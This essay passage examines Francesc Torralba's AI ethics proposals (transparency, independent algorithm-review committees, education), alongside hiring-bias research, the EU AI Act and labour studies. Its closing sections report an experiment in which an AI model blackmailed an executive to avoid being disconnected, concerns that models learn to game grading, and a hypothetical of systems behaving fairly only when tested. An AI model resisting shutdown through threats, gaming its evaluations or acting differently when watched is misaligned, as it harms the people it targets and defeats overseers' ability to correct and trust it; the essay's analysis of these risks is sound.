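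In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied employment up to the middle of 2025, using records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

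The timing fits an effect of AI, but young programmers faced other changes in those years, including higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations. Both papers cover much weaker systems than employers can buy at the end of 2026, so neither is a reliable guide to the next few years.

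If Brynjolfsson and his colleagues are right about young workers, the loss of jobs and the loss of skill are connected. Junior accountants learn to spot a bad set of books by preparing many ordinary ones. A firm that gives that work to a machine saves money now, but in fifteen years may have no senior accountants who can tell when the machine is wrong. The firm would have lost that ability without any one person deciding to give it up, and nobody could restore it alone.

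## Transparency, ethics committees and education

Torralba told La Salle students in January 2023 that he demands "an ethics of transparency". According to La Salle-URL, he wants to know who made an algorithm, how they made it and by what criteria. The criteria can discriminate, and people can't object to criteria they never learn about. He also wants independent committees to review algorithms, and he wants engineers and humanists to work together. Few people would disagree with these proposals in principle, but they are harder to apply to a particular system.

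### Hidden criteria

Torralba, Núria Tria, Mar Rosàs and Guillem Martí published a study of gender bias in hiring algorithms in *Lux Barcelona* (2022), a magazine on public transparency from the Área Metropolitana de Barcelona.

Their main example is Amazon, which the press accused in 2018 of building a hiring algorithm that favoured men. Torralba and his co-authors trace the fault to the training data, ten years of records on Amazon's own staff, most of whom were men. Reuters, which broke the story, described the data as applicants' CVs, and Amazon said its recruiters had never used the system to evaluate candidates. On either account, the system learned what a successful candidate looked like from mostly male examples, so it could favour men without anyone writing a rule against women.

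The *Lux Barcelona* article explains why deleting names and pronouns from CVs doesn't remove bias against women. Many women have gaps or part-time jobs in their work history from the years when they were raising children, and a system can detect this pattern. If it gives points for unbroken experience, the article says, it will be objective and unjust at the same time. The article cites *Bias in Bios* (2019) by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who trained systems to guess people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. Even after the researchers removed names and pronouns, the systems did better for one sex than the other in many occupations.

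Torralba's three questions are therefore not equally hard to answer. A supplier can easily say who built a system and, with some effort, how. The criteria are harder to state when the system learned from examples, because no engineer wrote them down. But the supplier knows what it trained the system to predict, such as "applicants whom managers approved in the past". That target is a criterion in a useful sense, since people chose it and could have chosen another, and a reader who knows it can guess what might go wrong. A transparency rule that required suppliers to disclose only this target would be modest and quite informative.

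By January 2025 Torralba was saying that transparency and explainability are essential "but not easy". In Ramon Llull University's account of the IQS lecture, he blames the specialised languages of technology, which turn AI into a "dark box" that the public can't judge. At La Salle he had called for translation between the disciplines. That would help people understand a privacy policy or a technical manual, but it would do little to explain why a system ranked a particular applicant as it did, because the engineers can't give the reasons even in technical terms.

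In *Algoritmes a les redaccions* (2023), the Catalan press council (Consell de la Informació de Catalunya) takes a more practical position on newsrooms. It accepts that some processes will stay unexplained, either for industrial reasons or because they are too complex. It asks newsrooms to be open about their data and to tell readers when a machine has written a text or chosen a recommendation, so that readers who find a mistake know what to attribute it to. Employers could already give job applicants the same kind of notice, without any progress in explaining how the models work.

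### Who would sit on the committees

At La Salle, Torralba described "interdisciplinary and independent" committees that would check algorithms against the Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two years later, at IQS, he added that they must reflect society's diversity and include young people, the elderly and representatives of different cultures and religions. He connected this with the digital divide, which he fears will shut many people out. He admitted that diversity makes consensus harder, but said it guarantees better representation.

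In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics with eight members, whom it had chosen partly for their differing views. Thousands of employees objected to one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before the members had debated any algorithms.

Torralba's proposal is also in some tension with his own research. The *Lux Barcelona* article reports a dispute about whether more diverse teams would build fairer systems. Some researchers recommend quotas. Others reply that being a woman doesn't make someone an expert on gender, and would rather bring in people who have studied the subject. The article leaves the debate open and points out that an organisation can do both. A committee could also include both kinds of people. A retired bus driver can say what it is like to be turned down at 58,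 which is worth hearing, but may not know how to check whether a system marks down everyone over 55, so the committee also needs a statistician.

### A committee reviews the ranking

Suppose such a committee, including its statistician, reviews the system that ranked 400 applicants for an accountant's job and put five forward for interview. Half the applicants are women, but four of the five chosen are men. This proves very little, because if the men and women were equally qualified, a perfectly fair system would still choose at least four men almost one time in five by chance.

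So the committee has to collect results from many employers. 100 similar vacancies have 500 interview places in total, and men would hardly ever get more than 300 of them by chance. If men got 400, the committee would know that chance alone didn't explain the result, though the men might still have had more experience.

Next, the committee can test the system by sending it two copies of one CV, identical except that the second has three years missing from the work history. If the first copy comes 40th and the second 190th, the committee has learned how much a career break lowers a candidate's ranking, even though nobody can explain the calculation. This is probably the best answer to Torralba's worry about explainability, because people can test a system they don't understand as long as they can choose any input and see the output.

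Several things would still escape the committee:

- Women who never applied. The *Lux Barcelona* authors mention research in which job advertisements in science and technology reached fewer women than men. In that case, a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, the main cause was that advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system that was only trying to save money showed the advertisement to men. A committee looking at the ranking would find nothing wrong.
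- Small groups. The same authors stress that disadvantages can combine, so that a black woman may fare worse than either black men or white women. But if only six of the 400 applicants are black women over 50, no statistical test on that vacancy will show it. Employers often don't record religion or disability at all.
- Good accountants whom the system ranked low. Nobody hired them, so nobody knows how they would have done.
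- Changes after the review, since the supplier may replace the model the following month.

Then the committee has to decide what to do about the career break. An employer can fairly consider it, because an accountant who has been away for three years may have missed changes in tax law. The Spanish Constitution forbids discrimination by sex but has no article on gaps in a CV. Lawyers call a neutral-looking rule indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a disadvantage without a good enough reason, and the committee would have to decide whether missed tax changes are a good enough reason. The Universal Declaration is even vaguer. Torralba's two texts rule out the blatant cases, but the committee would have to argue about the others, and the young, the old and the religious representatives are most likely to disagree on those. It would need a way to settle the argument, such as a vote with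 published dissents.

### Where algorethics comes from

Paolo Benanti, an Italian Franciscan who advised Pope Francis on technology, usually gets the credit for the word *algoretica*, which he used in the subtitle of a 2018 book. He wanted engineers to build moral values into machines in a form the machines could compute. He thought a well-designed system would also detect when it was uncertain and consult a person.

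In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. The signatories promised to respect six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. In an address for the occasion, Pope Francis used the term "algor-ethics", which he described as a bridge between ethical principles and technology through dialogue across disciplines. He used the term again before the G7 leaders in June 2024. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined the Call in January 2023.

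Torralba's demands are close to this programme. He asks for transparency and inclusion in almost the same words as the Call, and his communities of "physicists and theologians" are the kind of dialogue Francis had in mind. But Torralba mostly talks about the people who should review the machine, whereas Benanti starts with its design. Torralba's chapter in the Urgell book by Alsina and colleagues is titled "Hacia una algorética. Cuestiones abiertas" ("Towards an algorethics. Open questions"), so he evidently doesn't regard the subject as settled.

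Others have taken the idea in a more technical direction. In a student thesis at Comillas University in Madrid, Chavez Macias combines the principles of the Rome Call, software libraries that reduce bias, and Hans Jonas's ethics of responsibility into a guide to good practice that engineers could start using right away.

The Vatican returned to the subject in 2026 with Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which has a section on responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI that is very close to Torralba's own programme. Torralba, however, discussed other parts of the encyclical on television. According to the Royal European Academy of Doctors, he praised it for going beyond a "merely productivist vision" and for raising the question of what technology cannot replace. The academy reports no comments from him on committees or law.

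### Advice or law

The Rome Call is a pledge, and a company that breaks it pays no fine. It is less clear whether Torralba wants his ethics committees to make binding decisions. Spanish hospitals have two kinds of ethics committee. One advises doctors and families on hard cases, and they may ignore its advice. The other reviews drug trials, which cannot begin without its approval. Torralba says that his committees would be "responsible for reviewing" algorithms, which could describe either kind. Neither La Salle nor IQS reports him saying who would appoint them, or whether they could stop a company from selling a system. As it stands, he is proposing a review that is closer to advice than to binding law.

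Others in Catalonia have been blunter. According to the Ajuntament de Barcelona's summary of a conference in December 2020, one speaker, evidently the computer scientist Núria Oliver, said that only regulation can protect fundamental rights and that she didn't believe in self-regulation. She also defended algorithms, arguing that people are selfish, corrupt and prejudiced when they make decisions. In a document on AI and human rights, the Síndic de Greuges, the Catalan ombudsman, recalls a first meeting at which one of the technology giants announced that it was creating an ethics committee. The ombudsman would rather talk about human rights. A committee that the company appoints and can dissolve is clearly not what Torralba means by independent, but his proposal would be stronger if he said what would keep an independent committee from becoming one.

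The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The supplier must examine the system's training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build the system so that a person can oversee and override it. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system and put someone competent in charge of oversight. A rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Fines for breaking these rules go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

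The Act therefore covers much of what Torralba asks for under transparency, and it has penalties, which his committees lack. He goes further than the Act on independent review. Under the Act, suppliers of hiring systems can check their own compliance and sell the product without outside approval. Public bodies and some private firms, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but ordinary private employers need not. An independent committee could both check compliance and assess the effect on rights. It would make most sense as an addition to the law, with a right to see the supplier's documents and run its own tests.

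The duties for hiring systems were originally due to apply to employers and suppliers from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in spring 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states backed a new date of 2 December 2027.

Aleix Valls, founder of the company We Artificial, told Ortega (2026, *Regular la IA, una utopia?*) that regulation has to be flexible because the technology keeps changing. That is a fair argument for committees, which can revise their tests faster than a parliament can amend a law, but not for relying on committees alone, since a supplier could then refuse to show them anything.

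### Engineers, humanists and teachers

According to Ramon Llull University, Torralba told the IQS alumni that humanists don't know how the technology works, while technologists find it hard to spot an ethical dilemma. He concluded that universities, which employ both, are the best place for them to work together. The remark explains why adding an ethics course to an engineering degree may achieve little. In the hiring example, the statistician and the philosopher need to look at the system together, because the statistician can measure the penalty for a career break without seeing that it raises a moral question, and the philosopher may not know that the penalty can be measured.

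Universities have limits as hosts for an AI ethics committee because they rarely have access to commercial systems, and many of their AI laboratories take money from the companies that make those systems. A university committee, too, would need some guarantee of independence.

Speaking as a teacher in Madrid in 2024, Torralba said that the classroom has lost its monopoly on knowledge, that this affects the teacher's authority, and that "we can no longer guarantee that the human being is the source", according to the Fundación Pablo VI. He said teachers should now accompany students differently, by helping them to discern and to find out what they want to do with their lives.

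The monopoly was never complete, because students had libraries and later the internet. His remark about the source describes a newer problem, which is that a good essay is no longer decent evidence that the student has thought about the subject.

Discernment is a sensible aim, but it depends on knowledge. A student who has learned no accounting can't tell sound accounts from false ones, however well a teacher has trained their judgement. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested part of this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The study covered only one subject and a few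 sessions, with a 2023 model. Still, it suggests that teachers should keep requiring students to learn things that a chatbot can already supply, and that the design of the tool matters as much as the teacher's new role.

### The distant future

There is a good case for Torralba's advice to the IQS alumni, in January 2025, not to spend time on hypothetical debates about AI's distant future. The woman in 212th place lost her chance of the job this year, and a committee could find the fault and have the supplier correct it within months. Nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. Talk of the far future can also serve the interests of technology magnates. Antonio Diéguez, in Letras Libres (2026), describes a story they like to tell, in which uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, a friendly one would save it, and they must therefore have a free hand to build the friendly one. People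 occupied with this story may forget to ask the magnates about hiring software.

Several people who know or write about the field share Torralba's priorities. Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre and used to work at Meta, said that AI is "not going to kill us all" and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions (del Castillo, 2026, *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*). Quiceno Osorio argues that the danger is probably not that machines will turn against us, because we shouldn't expect them to do things beyond their architecture (2025, *La inteligencia artificial y el riesgo de una analogía invertida*).

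That last argument is weak. A language model's architecture allows it to write any text, including a threat. Gabriel Fernández Borsot, who teaches humanities in Barcelona, describes such a case in UIC Barcelona's *Gabriel Fernández Borsot, speaker at the 11th Symposium* (2026). In a simulation, an AI system learns that an executive is about to disconnect it, finds evidence in the company's email that he is having an affair, and threatens to reveal it. Anthropic published a similar experiment in 2025, and in one version its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in an office. But nobody had programmed the model to blackmail anyone. Valls's point that AI has no will of its own doesn't remove the worry either, since a chess program can beat nearly everyone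 without a will to win.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. His reason is that companies now train models by rewarding high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and he worries that models are learning to game the grading.

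If he is right, Torralba's committees could also misjudge the systems they test, because a system that has learned to do well in tests might treat the committee's paired CVs fairly and real applicants differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars deceived emissions inspectors in much the same way for years, because engineers had programmed them to detect the test. A committee would have to compare its results with what the system did in actual use. Even then, a body that reviews hiring software against the Constitution is not equipped to stop a takeover. Stopping one would require powers over how companies train and release their most advanced models.

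Christiano may well be wrong about the three years, and Canton thinks such warnings are premature. But someone who accepts Torralba's advice still has to look at the evidence on timing before setting the subject aside, and much of that evidence is newer than the lecture.

Torralba doesn't seem to have changed his mind since. On television in 2026 he was still talking about present-day dangers. In the October interview with Filosofía & co., he complained that technologists have become the new messiahs, but that complaint concerns people who promise salvation, which Christiano was not doing.
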